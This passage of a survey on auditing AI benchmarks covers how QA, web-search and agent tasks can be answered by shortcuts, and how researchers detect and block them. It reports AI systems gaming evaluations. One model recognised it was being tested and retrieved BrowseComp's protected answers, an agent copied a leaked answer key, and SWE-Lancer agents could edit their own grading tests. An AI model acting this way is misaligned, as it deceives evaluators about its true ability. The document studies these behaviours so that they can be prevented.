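In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave these added documents to three later open models, and the scores stayed the same or rose slightly. They suspected that the documents were too easy to dismiss because nothing connected them to the rest of the material.

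The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that formed a complete path to a wrong answer. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can fit in the arena where a hockey team, the Lewiston Maineiacs, played its home games. For the false path, the researchers changed "home" to "playoff". One false paragraph says the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the other says that this arena holds 4,500 spectators. To reject this path, a solver has to notice that the question asks about home games.

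With two or four false paragraphs, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77 to 53 and Llama-2-70B's fell from 68 to 53. On a smaller sample, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87 to 80 with two false paragraphs and from 91 to 77 with four.

Similar-looking details caused much of these drops, even when they did not form a complete false chain. When the researchers mixed paragraphs from different false chains so that they no longer connected, scores still fell by 7 to 25 points. Connected chains lowered scores by a further 3 to 8 points for three models, but lowered GPT-3.5's score slightly less than the disconnected paragraphs did.

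A drop in accuracy also doesn't show which hops the model used. A model might answer 4,500 because it ignored the team and looked for any arena's capacity, or because it followed the chain but misread "home". The newer models in the audit by Tao and colleagues mostly avoided the wrong answers, but could often still reach the right one when a hop's evidence was missing.

### Rewritten passages and questions about each hop

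Other benchmarks change the facts throughout. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace names and other key information in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change the wording. They created a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage, with a sub-question for every hop.

GPT-4 got 70% exact matches on ordinary HotpotQA questions but only 53% on the new two-hop ones. The paper suggests that memory had inflated the first score, but the two sets had different questions about different passages, so the new questions may just have been harder. *MemoReason* (2026) makes the related criticism that rewriting passages can change their sentence structure and the position of the evidence. It avoids this by using the same templates for its real and fictional versions.

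A closer comparison in the CofCA paper gives a smaller gap. On HotpotQA passages, GPT-4 scored 71% before any changes, 66% after the replacements and 63% after the translation. The translation was meant to change only the wording, so the drop of about two points suggests how much a change of style can lower the score.

On the two-hop set, GPT-4 answered the full question and both sub-questions correctly 36.3% of the time. Another 8.0% of the time, it answered the full question correctly but got at least one sub-question wrong. The overall scores don't separate out these cases, which make up 18% of GPT-4's correct answers to the full question and 57% of those from the weaker GPT-3.5. Memory is an unlikely explanation because the facts were changed, but exact matching probably marked some good sub-question answers as wrong.

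Two later datasets also use false chains. FalseCoTQA adds them to MuSiQue questions. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) both change the entities in the correct chain and add false chains that branch off at different hops. They report that models did much worse on it than on standard datasets. Branching at different hops is an improvement because a false chain that tests only the first relation won't catch a solver that skips the second.

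### How REALHOP rebuilds a question

REALHOP, the method that Tao and colleagues developed after their audit, adds at least one competing chain for every hop. It has three main steps.

First, a model replaces the people, places and things in the chain with invented ones. In the paper's example, a question about Alan Reed becomes one about Evan Hale, whose son wrote the manuscript *Winter Letters*, now on display at Harbor Museum. The original passages stay as background, but they don't contain the new answer.

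Second, the model splits at least half of the relations, including the last one, into premises that a solver must combine. For example, it replaces the statement that *Winter Letters* is at Harbor Museum with two sentences. One lists the manuscript under entry E7 in a catalogue, and the other gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The official hop count stays the same.

Third, the model writes the competing chains. For the Orrin Tower question, they could look like this:

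1. **Tower to architect:** Tomas Rell was the tower's structural engineer. He was born in Skelby, and the Vesk runs through Skelby.
2. **Architect to birthplace:** Calloway trained in Port Ennis, and the Corrow runs through Port Ennis.
3. **Birthplace to river:** The Hask supplies Dunmere's drinking water.

Each competing chain fits the question except at one relation. A model that accepts anyone connected with the tower may answer with the Vesk, and one that accepts any town in Calloway's life may answer with the Corrow. The auditor can therefore use a wrong answer as a clue to which relation the model missed.

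Tao and colleagues call these chains *Strict*. They also use *Flexible* chains, which can break at a later hop than the one they are meant to protect and may lose some of their facts during checking. They drop any question that doesn't keep at least one complete Strict chain for every hop.

The researchers add the new sentences to existing passages without noting that a competing answer is wrong. They then run automated and model-based checks for missing facts, unclear references and unintended correct answers. Unlike WebDetective, they don't use deletion results to decide which questions to keep, which makes a high BNR more impressive.

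### Results on paired questions

Tao and colleagues compared 790 MuSiQue questions with their rebuilt versions, using the same three models as in the audit. Average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with full evidence fell from 87% to about 77%, and on the rebuilt questions it ranged from 68.5% for Qwen to 83.5% for Gemini.

The accuracy matters because guessing can also produce a high BNR. A model that picks at random among five rivers gets 20% of questions right with full evidence. After a deletion, it gets only 20% of those right again, so its BNR is 80%. An accuracy of 77% rules out such guessing as the main explanation.

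The increase in BNR was about the same on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so it didn't come from a change in which questions counted. Unstable answers explain little of it either. On the rebuilt questions, the models kept 90% to 93% of their right answers when irrelevant text was deleted, but only about 6% when a hop's paragraph was deleted. When they got a rebuilt question wrong with full evidence, roughly two thirds of their answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain.

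The method also worked on the 81 FRAMES questions from the audit. BNR rose from about 7% to 89%, while accuracy fell from about 98% to between 68% and 86%, depending on the model.

The researchers tested each change on a smaller set of 73 MuSiQue questions to find out which ones mattered. The table gives averages in percent for the three current models and the accuracy of six earlier ones, including GPT-4o.

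| Version | BNR, current models | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| Rewritten evidence only | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| With Flexible chains | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| With Strict chains | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| With both | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

Rewriting the evidence raised BNR by about 35 points and lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points, so a benchmark can require more of the chain without becoming much harder. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the invented names from that of the split relations.

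Even with the rewriting, the models answered correctly after 42% of deletions. They couldn't have remembered an invented museum, so they must have found or guessed it from the remaining text, which is easy if only one museum fits the question. Competing chains add other candidates, which probably explains why either kind of chain raised BNR by almost 30 more points.

Using both kinds added only about five points of BNR over using Strict chains alone, and the drop in accuracy was similar. A benchmark maker with a limited budget could reasonably use only Strict chains.

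The earlier models lost 46 points of accuracy between the original and the full version, while the current ones lost 12. Tao and colleagues didn't measure BNR for the earlier models. The 46-point drop shows that the rebuilt questions were much harder for those models, but not that they had relied more on shortcuts in the originals.

### Competing chains that are also correct

A competing chain can accidentally give the question a second valid answer. If the Maineiacs played playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, some of those may well have been home games. In the Orrin Tower example, a reader might assume that a river supplying Dunmere's water also runs through the town. A model that gives such an answer loses credit even though its reading is reasonable. The second answer can also inflate BNR, because a model that switches to it after a deletion counts as having needed the deleted evidence.

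Human checks have found some of these cases. Jiang and Bansal found no contradictions in 50 altered questions. Bhuiya and colleagues found none in 100 questions where they had changed a name, but discarded 13 of the 132 where they had changed an ordinary word. For REALHOP, reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled MuSiQue questions. In the other two, a pronoun in the correct chain referred to the wrong thing.

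Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 49 questions to five people and concluded that the false paragraphs didn't trouble them. But the participants answered only 71% correctly on average, although they saw just the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. The study had no comparison group without the false sentences, so it can't show how much these misled people.

A stricter check is to remove the correct chain, leave the competing ones, and ask a person whether the documents still answer the question. If the person confidently answers "the Hask", the third chain is too close to the truth and needs rewriting.

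### Invented questions and natural ones

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that questions built from invented entities and planned chains don't cover the full range of questions people ask. For example, few people need to work out a manuscript's location from a numbered catalogue entry. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from awkward sentences inserted into articles on other topics.

Some real tasks, though, are fairly similar to a test with invented people and competing chains. The hospital's patient files are full of near misses, such as two patients with similar names or a drug that a doctor considered but didn't prescribe. The test is a poorer guide to how well a research assistant answers questions about famous buildings, where the documents may contain no close alternatives.

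Rebuilding a question also keeps its structure, including any faults. Tao and colleagues removed seven of the 80 questions first chosen for the smaller experiment because the question or its reference answer was defective. One asked "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?", and all nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza, which is true but didn't match the reference. New names and competing chains can't fix a question like that, so someone should read the originals before rebuilding them.

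## Checking tasks that are solved by searching the web

Deleting all the evidence for a hop is nearly impossible on the open web, though it is easy when the agent has only ten documents. An auditor who wants to hide Calloway's birthplace can filter her biography out of the agent's search results, but an obituary, a local history site and several copied encyclopedia entries may also give it, and nobody knows how many such pages exist. If the agent still names the Tarrow, the auditor can't tell whether it skipped the hop or found the birthplace somewhere else.

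Auditors therefore rely on less direct checks, and the cheapest is to read the question.

### Questions that give away the route

*Demystifying deep search* distinguishes two kinds of hint. A *path hint* gives the steps that lead to the answer. In "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", the steps are to look up the brother, then the stepmother, then her husband. The Orrin Tower question and many HotpotQA questions also contain path hints. A *specification hint* describes the answer by its attributes, as BrowseComp questions do. The paper's example asks for a radio presenter and former footballer whose wife is at least 20 years younger than him and was a Labor candidate in 2007.

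Questions in the WebDetective benchmark don't hint at which connections lead to the answer. For example, one question is just "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", and the agent has to work out that his brother and stepmother are useful leads.

A path hint saves the agent from planning, but the agent still has to look up every hop, whereas a specification hint can let it skip some. For example, if the radio station has only one presenter who used to play football, the agent can find him without learning anything about his wife.

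Following a stated path is arguably also a skill worth measuring. People often know the path and want someone else to do the looking up. For example, a doctor might ask for the last prescription written by the specialist who saw a patient in March. Agents can also fail at this. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) joins single-fact questions into chains of two to four hops, which agents answer using a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Questions built this way presumably state most of their path. Even so, GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 70% of the two-hop chains correctly and only 39% of the four-hop ones, as judged by a model. On the four-hop chains it took about 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong, so its failures mostly involved taking extra steps rather than stopping early.

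The reply seems right, as long as claims about an agent's ability are limited to what the questions test. A high score on questions with path hints is evidence that an agent can carry out a search plan, but not much evidence that it can devise one. Asking the same questions with and without the hints would measure both abilities.

### A closed copy of Wikipedia

Agents can still take shortcuts when a question contains no hints. On the open web, "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" is probably a single-hop question, because some page is likely to name him. WebDetective makes it a multi-hop question by having agents search a closed copy of Wikipedia that hides each entity in the chain until the agent visits the previous entity's page. The agent can reach Chad only through Kane's page, Nicole only through Chad's, and Graham, the answer, only through Nicole's.

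WebDetective scores searching and the use of evidence separately. It first checks whether the agent had enough information. Each link in the chain counts as known if the agent visited the right page or if its model can supply the fact in a fill-in-the-blank question. An agent that took a different route also passes this check if a judge model can answer the original question from the pages the agent visited.

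Two further scores cover what the agent did next. One rewards right answers when the agent had enough information and penalizes them when it did not. The other does the reverse for refusals. The "generation score" is the average of the two, multiplied by the share of questions on which the agent had enough information. Without the multiplication, an agent could score well by barely searching and refusing nearly every question. For example, xAI's Grok-4 scored 56.2 for using evidence and 37.6 for refusing, an average of 46.9. It had enough information on 74% of the questions, so its generation score was 34.7.

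The paper tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 questions. OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, with 56.0% correct, followed by o3 with 53.5%, then GPT-5 and Grok-4 with 50.5% each. GPT-5 had enough information on 79% of the questions, so it often failed to turn that information into a correct answer. Its refusal score was also low, at 8.9. Doubao-1.6-Flash, a small ByteDance model, had the highest refusal score, 54.0, but answered just 13.5% of the questions correctly. Current agents would probably do much better.

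The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is combining evidence rather than finding it, but this may be partly a result of the scoring. The prompt "Kane Cornes has brother ___?" reveals that the brother matters, which the original question leaves out. A model could answer such prompts correctly for the whole family and still not go through the brother when given the original question. WebDetective would count this as a failure to use evidence, although the model failed to discover the path.

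Going by the published rates, GPT-5 had enough information on 158 questions but got about 80 of them wrong. In 52 of those cases, it could answer correctly when given only the relevant pages it had visited, so the clutter from the rest of its search probably caused these errors. In the other 28, it failed even when given only the relevant pages. The second kind of failure was more common across all 25 models, but the first was more common for most of the strongest ones.

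In a larger collection, finding the right documents can become the main difficulty. In LAKEQA, where agents search about 40 million documents, Wang and colleagues report that agents failed mostly because they never found or opened the documents they needed.

### The shortest possible search

Masking requires control over every page. For questions about the open web, an auditor can instead ask how little searching an agent needs to do to answer them. Deng and colleagues formalize this in FORT, their method for generating search questions to train agents.

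A question can be treated as a set of clues. An *identifying subset* is any group of clues that only the right answer satisfies. The full set is identifying by design, but if a smaller group is too, the agent can ignore the other clues. A *route* is a series of queries that returns evidence for every clue in an identifying subset. Each query can use only names and other details from the question or from earlier results, so the agent can't search for a person by name until it has seen that name.

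Two quantities limit how short a route can be for an identifying subset *P*:

- *M(P)* is the smallest number of search calls that could return all the evidence if the agent already knew every name it had to search for.
- *d(P)* is the smallest number of calls that must happen one after another, because each needs something that the previous one found.

No route for *P* can be shorter than either number. Since the agent may use whichever identifying subset is easiest, the bound takes the minimum over all of them:

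*search calls ≥ min over P of max(M(P), d(P))*

Suppose a question asks for a river and gives five clues about a town on its banks. The town was the birthplace of an architect who designed a tower in the 1930s. It has a medieval bridge, it once had a paper mill, and one of its mayors had been a sculptor. It also holds the Lantern Eel Festival every May. The agent is meant to identify the architect from the tower, then find her birthplace and the river, with extra searches to confirm the other clues.

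Only one town has a Lantern Eel Festival, and the question includes the festival's name. A single search for that name is enough, because it returns a page that lists the location as Dunmere, on the banks of the Tarrow. The festival clue is an identifying subset on its own, and *M* and *d* are both 1. Making the intended chain longer or adding ten more clues would not remove this shortcut, because the agent could ignore the additions.

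Now suppose the question mentions only "a food festival in spring". If the evidence for every identifying subset takes at least three calls to collect, and every route includes at least four calls that must be made in order, the bound rises to four calls.

The bound applies to an idealized solver that never guesses and knows nothing about the subject beforehand. A real agent can beat it by remembering the answer, or take far longer, for instance by starting with the tower and never trying the festival. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real web question without knowing what every page says, but question writers can use it to see what to avoid.

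### Four ways to shorten a search

One source may cover several clues, which lowers *M*. Deng and colleagues describe a question about a Pacific holding company with roots in Apia and a founder from the hospitality industry. The first search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and matched several clues.

A single clue may also be selective enough to identify the answer on its own. One question asks for the year that fits four conditions, including the signing of a refugee convention and a grappling match in South America. The agent began by searching for only one condition, the first regular color broadcasts on US television. The results pointed to 1951, and the agent then checked the other conditions against that year.

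The question may contain a name, number or phrase that the agent can search for directly, without having to discover anything first. In a question about a Canadian union leader, the agent copied the words "want to work, not protest" into a query almost unchanged and found Jack Munro's name in the results. The Lantern Eel Festival example has both this problem and the previous one.

The fourth risk is that the agent may use prior knowledge instead of searching. One question described a legendary queen who died after a naval battle, and it also mentioned a Roman conqueror and a boundary river. The agent proposed Cleopatra before its first search.

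FORT has a remedy for each risk:

- It takes clues from different sources and creates facts that no single page is likely to state, such as that two artists performed at the same venue.
- It prefers bland facts. For Marie Curie, it would choose that she worked at a French university over her Nobel Prizes in two sciences.
- It leaves out the names of intermediate entities and makes exact values vaguer, so 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century".
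- It starts from obscure entities, especially those without an English Wikipedia page.

### Reading a search trajectory

A trajectory shows how much of the search a question required. Deng and colleagues take three measurements from each successful run: the number of search calls, the round in which the right answer first appears, and whether the model states the answer before it appears in any search result. A round is one turn by the model and can include several calls. The answer counts as appearing if it is in either a search result or the model's visible text.

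Suppose two agents each make 40 calls before answering "the Tarrow". In the first run, the name appears in round 2 and the agent spends the remaining rounds checking it. In the second, the name first appears in round 35, after the agent has found Calloway and Dunmere. Only the second run looks like a long search for the answer, although both have the same number of calls.

This happens in real datasets. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-397B on 200 questions from each of five search datasets. All columns except accuracy cover only successful runs.

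| Question set | Search calls | Round of first appearance | Named before found (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 47.8 | 3.4 | 27.3 | 49.5 |
| DeepDive | 47.7 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 94.0 |
| OpenSeeker | 84.7 | 9.3 | 31.9 | 67.5 |
| REDSearcher | 92.1 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 59.5 |
| FORT | 141.0 | 46.9 | 10.7 | 60.5 |

DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K required almost the same number of calls, but the answer appeared much earlier on DeepResearch-9K. Accuracy would have been misleading, because by that measure DeepResearch-9K looks far harder.

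The measurements also depend on the model. On average, OpenSeeker took 50.2 calls and the answer appeared at round 2.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the solver, compared with 84.7 calls and round 9.3 with Qwen. An auditor should therefore compare question sets using the same model and search engine, and repeat the comparison with a second model if possible.

An answer can appear early even when the task has no shortcut. "Tarrow" could turn up in a list of the country's rivers long before the agent has any reason to choose it. An answer can also appear late because the agent searched poorly rather than because the chain is long. Deng and colleagues had a model trace which searches depended on earlier results, and the length of these chains correlated only weakly with the round in which the answer first appeared (0.31 for the other datasets and 0.36 for FORT).

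Naming the answer early is a more reliable sign of a shortcut. Human annotators read 200 runs without knowing how the automatic measure had classified them. They judged that the model had proposed the answer before finding support for it in 89 of the 100 flagged runs, but that it did so in only 3 of the 100 others. An agent that lists ten possible rivers before it starts searching may still name the right one by luck, so the auditor has to read some of the flagged runs.

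### Removing shortcuts from draft questions

To see how much FORT's controls matter, Deng and colleagues removed six of them one after another and tested each version on 3,000 questions. With all six gone, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and the average number of calls fell from 92.3 to 30.7. The answer appeared at round 4.5 on average instead of 16.1. The share of successful runs in which the model named the answer before finding it rose from 12.7% to 26.1%.

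They also removed three controls individually. Removing the one that makes exact values vaguer had the largest effect. Accuracy rose to 78.8%, and the answer appeared at round 9.3. This control probably makes questions harder partly by making them ambiguous. In a manual check of 50 finished questions that had needed no repair, 8% could be read in another way that gave a different answer. That is too few to explain most of the drop in accuracy, but it means that searches sometimes fail because the question is ambiguous.

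Before accepting a draft question, FORT has a strong search agent try it. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 30 calls, the draft probably has a shortcut, and the system rewrites the clues. If the agent fails, the system looks for clues that are too vague. One draft asked for the director of a film released in the year that the Soviet Union shot down an aircraft that had departed from an airport with four runways. These details identified the incident and therefore the year. The revision mentioned only "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport.

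The repair succeeded for 70% of the drafts with suspected shortcuts. The average number of calls rose from 28.7 to 55.6, and the average round in which the answer appeared rose from 5.4 to 12.1. Rewriting clues did less to stop the model from answering from memory, since the share of runs in which it named the answer before the answer appeared fell only from 15.7% to 12.4%. Of the drafts that the agent had failed to solve, 40% became solvable.

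A trigger based only on the number of calls can miss shortcuts. OpenSeeker's questions averaged 50 calls with DeepSeek even though the answer appeared almost immediately, and a draft like that would pass the threshold. An auditor who uses this method could add a second trigger for drafts where the answer appears in the first few rounds.

Shortcuts may also make questions less useful for training. Deng and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 trajectories from other datasets, in three versions that averaged 30, 65 and 100 calls. The model scored 55.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on BrowseComp, respectively. It scored 63.9% when trained on 3,000 FORT trajectories, which also averaged 100 calls. On average, the answer appeared at round 18.9 in the FORT trajectories and round 10.7 in the others.

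The 3.2-point advantage is suggestive, but each model had only one BrowseComp run, and with 1,266 questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A second experiment gives more support, since a small model trained on questions from the full method scored 61.9%, compared with 54.9% when trained on questions made without any of the six controls. Those two question sets also differed in search length, so only the first experiment separates the effect of shortcuts from the effect of longer searches.

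### Answers that leak onto the web

Deng and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, when they tested their agents, because an agent can find whole benchmarks there with their answers. Even a question with no other shortcut becomes a single-hop question once someone has posted its answer online.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, measured how often search agents retrieve a copy of the benchmark they are being tested on. It ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks and checked their retrieved sources for copies hosted on Hugging Face. Agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, around 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% in GPQA (graduate-level science). In one run, an agent calculated its own answer, then found the posted answer and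 switched to it.

To measure the effect, they blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. This form of deletion works on the web because the auditor knows which site to block.

Spread over all of Humanity's Last Exam, that comes to about half a point. The paper argues that a 3% leak can decide which model ranks first, citing two OpenAI models that were 2.2 points apart. Half a point would not have reversed that order. But blocking one site gives only a minimum estimate of the leak, since answers can also appear in papers, blogs and copies elsewhere. When the researchers excluded all pages published after each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Perplexity's deep research agent on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, but others presumably just had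 useful information.

Leaks are much more common for old exam questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three grades of leak. In the mildest, a search returns links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. In the second, the agent retrieves the question's wording or source without the answer, and in the third it retrieves both question and answer. The table shows how often the third grade occurred alongside the agent's scores, both in percent.

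| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Score, all questions | Score, questions with no leak of any grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| MMLU, medical part | 7.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| MedQA | 2.7 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 2.0 | 24.8 | 20.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 |

The paper says that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, which matches the difference between the last two columns for Humanity's Last Exam. That is probably too high, because the agent found leaked answers for only 3 of those 149 questions, so copying them can have added at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, the agent did better on the questions without leaks. The comparison is valid only if the two groups of questions are equally difficult, and they evidently aren't. Han and colleagues avoided this problem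 by blocking the leak and repeating the same questions.

Leak rates also vary greatly between agents. On MedQA, Tongyi retrieved the answer for 2.7% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 questions sampled. Evaluators therefore can't use a rate measured with one agent to correct another agent's score.

An agent may also search for the benchmark's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model suspected during a BrowseComp question that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and obtained the protected answers.

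In the model's system card, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after improving its detection of such cases. For the multi-agent version, the new method flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points, which would have been unfair because the agents could solve most of the questions without the leaks. For the best single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

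Each time someone runs a benchmark on the live web, it can leak a little more, even if nobody posts the answers. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, an informal post about Anthropic's findings, notes that some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages. Agents working on a benchmark leave pieces of their searches on these pages, where later agents may find them.

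### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

A fixed collection of documents gives the auditor back most of the control lost on the open web. Search results stay the same from one run to the next, and nobody can add an answer key later. The auditor can also delete evidence, as *LiveBrowseComp* did with the supporting documents in BrowseComp-Plus. But agents no longer have to cope with the real web's size, changing pages and unreliable sources, so a good score may not carry over to the open web.

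If the collection also marks the documents each question needs, the auditor can count how often an agent succeeds without reading them. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper and follows citations to the one or two papers, among about 300 candidates, that hold the answer. It can read a paper's sections only through one tool, so the auditor can tell from the log which papers it has opened.

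GPT-5.3 Codex answered 82.5% of these questions correctly. The published figures imply that it opened all the needed papers on about 73% of the questions and got about 90% of those right, which gives 65.5 points of its score. The other 17 points, a fifth of the total, came from questions where it had not opened every needed paper. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 got about 6 of its 77.5 points from such questions.

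Guessing explains only part of Codex's 17 points. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right, but Codex got about 63% of these questions right. It also scored 48.6% closed-book on the whole benchmark, so it probably knew some of the answers or inferred them from the options. In other cases, an abstract or an unmarked paper may have contained the answer. With a fixed collection, an auditor can test for this by removing everything the agent read and asking the question again.

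## Checking tasks whose steps are actions

In software, office and computer-use tasks, a hop is an action the agent must take or a state it must reach before it can continue. In the Orrin Tower example, the agent looks up Calloway's identification number in a register, opens the right building file and corrects a date. The grader usually checks only the date, so an agent that guesses the file or comes across a list of the expected changes gets the same credit as one that looked up the number.

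The tests for question answering have rough counterparts here. The easiest is to run an agent that does nothing, much like a closed-book run. The auditor can also remove the tool that a step is meant to require. If the auditor suspects a particular shortcut, the best test is to block it and run the task again. This is the reverse of the deletion test because it removes only the shortcut and leaves the intended chain in place.

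### Credit for doing nothing

A do-nothing agent, which ends every task immediately without using any tools, should score zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored only 35%.

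The 38% are tasks that the benchmark's makers deliberately made impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. The grader checks that the booking hasn't changed, which is also true if the agent never looked anything up. In the retail half of the benchmark, 6% of tasks have this problem.

The 38% overestimate of performance that Zhu and colleagues report applies only to the do-nothing agent. A real agent may have refused many of these requests for the right reason. The flaw can add at most 38 points to its score, and someone would have to read the agent's runs to find the actual amount.

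Auditors should try more than one kind of trivial agent. In OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop, about 8% of tasks are impossible, and the agent has to say so. An agent that outputs nothing should get no credit for those tasks, but one that declares every task impossible would pass them all.

Few benchmark makers report this kind of test. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) compared six benchmarks for agents that use tools, and its own was the only one with a published score for a trivial agent, which passed none of 397 tasks.

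That rules out only the crudest shortcut, but some MultiVerse tasks also allow a check on a particular hop. In these tasks, only a simulated user knows a necessary detail, such as the new time for a family dinner. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent never asked. An auditor could count how many of those attempts passed anyway. In each of them, the agent must have guessed the detail or benefited from a mistake in the task or its grading.

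### Taking away a tool

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a web agent that only writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, a benchmark meant to test how well agents navigate websites. Developers had been reporting WebVoyager scores of around 90%.

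This shows that about half the tasks didn't require much navigation, but not that the stronger agents relied on Google. Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. The limited agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks. It still solved nearly half of the easy ones, which take a person five steps or fewer, compared with 18% of the medium ones and 3% of those that take eleven or more.

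They then tested six full agents on the new benchmark, starting each task on a given website and telling the agents not to use Google Search. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, scored 61%. The drop from 90% has several possible causes, since the new tasks were harder and people, rather than a model, graded the results. An agent can also ignore an instruction not to search. To measure the effect of the shortcut alone, an auditor would run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with search and once with it blocked.

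Similarly, OSWorld tasks may not all require the graphical interface, the windows and buttons that a person would use. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the benchmark's tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands, and that in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short programs. For example, one task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of code. For these estimates, one researcher read and categorized all the tasks, and another checked a sample.

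*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) came close to testing this directly. It gave tasks from the revised version of OSWorld to two coding agents, which work mainly through typed commands, and added no special method for controlling the interface. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%, about two thirds of what the same models scored as ordinary computer-use agents (78.7% and 78.0%).

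An audit of the coding agents' results raised their scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. Comparing these with the ordinary agents' 78% would be unfair, because the ordinary agents' results were not audited and their score might have risen too. The experiment also left the interface available, and a coding agent can write a program that clicks on things. A strict test would block such programs and compare the results task by task.

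The OSWorld leaderboard now lists models that work only through the interface separately from those that can also run code. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% in the interface-only group. These groups are based on the tools that evaluators provided, but Epoch AI found cases where models without a coding tool downloaded software to edit spreadsheets with code. An auditor therefore still has to check what the agent did.

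The distinction matters mainly to users whose software works only by clicking, such as a company with an old accounting program.

### Faulty graders and revised benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. *Task validity* means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means the grader gives credit if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven failed task validity and seven failed outcome validity.

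In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, agents could alter the tests that graded them and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench tested programs on too narrow a range of inputs, which inflated the share it counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

Other faults lower scores. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. An auditor who removes a shortcut and sees the agent fail therefore has to check that the task can still be done.

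Several of these benchmarks have changed since the studies came out or have successors:

- **OSWorld:** A revision in July 2025 changed most of the instructions and graders, and its makers later changed another 10% of the instructions. Scores from different dates are therefore hard to compare. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld2.0*, introduced a successor with longer tasks.
- **τ-bench:** It has had two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench.
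- **WebVoyager:** Online-Mind2Web is a replacement by a different group, so the original tasks remain in circulation.
- **CVE-Bench:** Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to correct this cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

A new version may keep an old fault, so it is worth running the trivial agents again on each release.

### Proving that a shortcut affected the score

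Baselines show which shortcuts a benchmark allows, but finding out which ones agents took requires reading their trajectories. Two groups published large audits of trajectories in 2026.

Shao and colleagues built an audit method called HackDetect, which flags a run only when there is evidence that the benchmark exposed something that could raise the score, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but submits its own work isn't flagged, and neither is one that copies hidden answers but scores zero. HackDetect doesn't require all three kinds of evidence when the fault is in the grader alone, such as when it gives full marks to an empty submission.

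HackDetect first picks out possible evidence from the record of a run. A language model, GPT-5.5 in this study, then judges each item against the task's rules and cites the exact place in the record that supports its judgment. The last step checks that the cited evidence exists and that it connects the shortcut to the credit the agent received.

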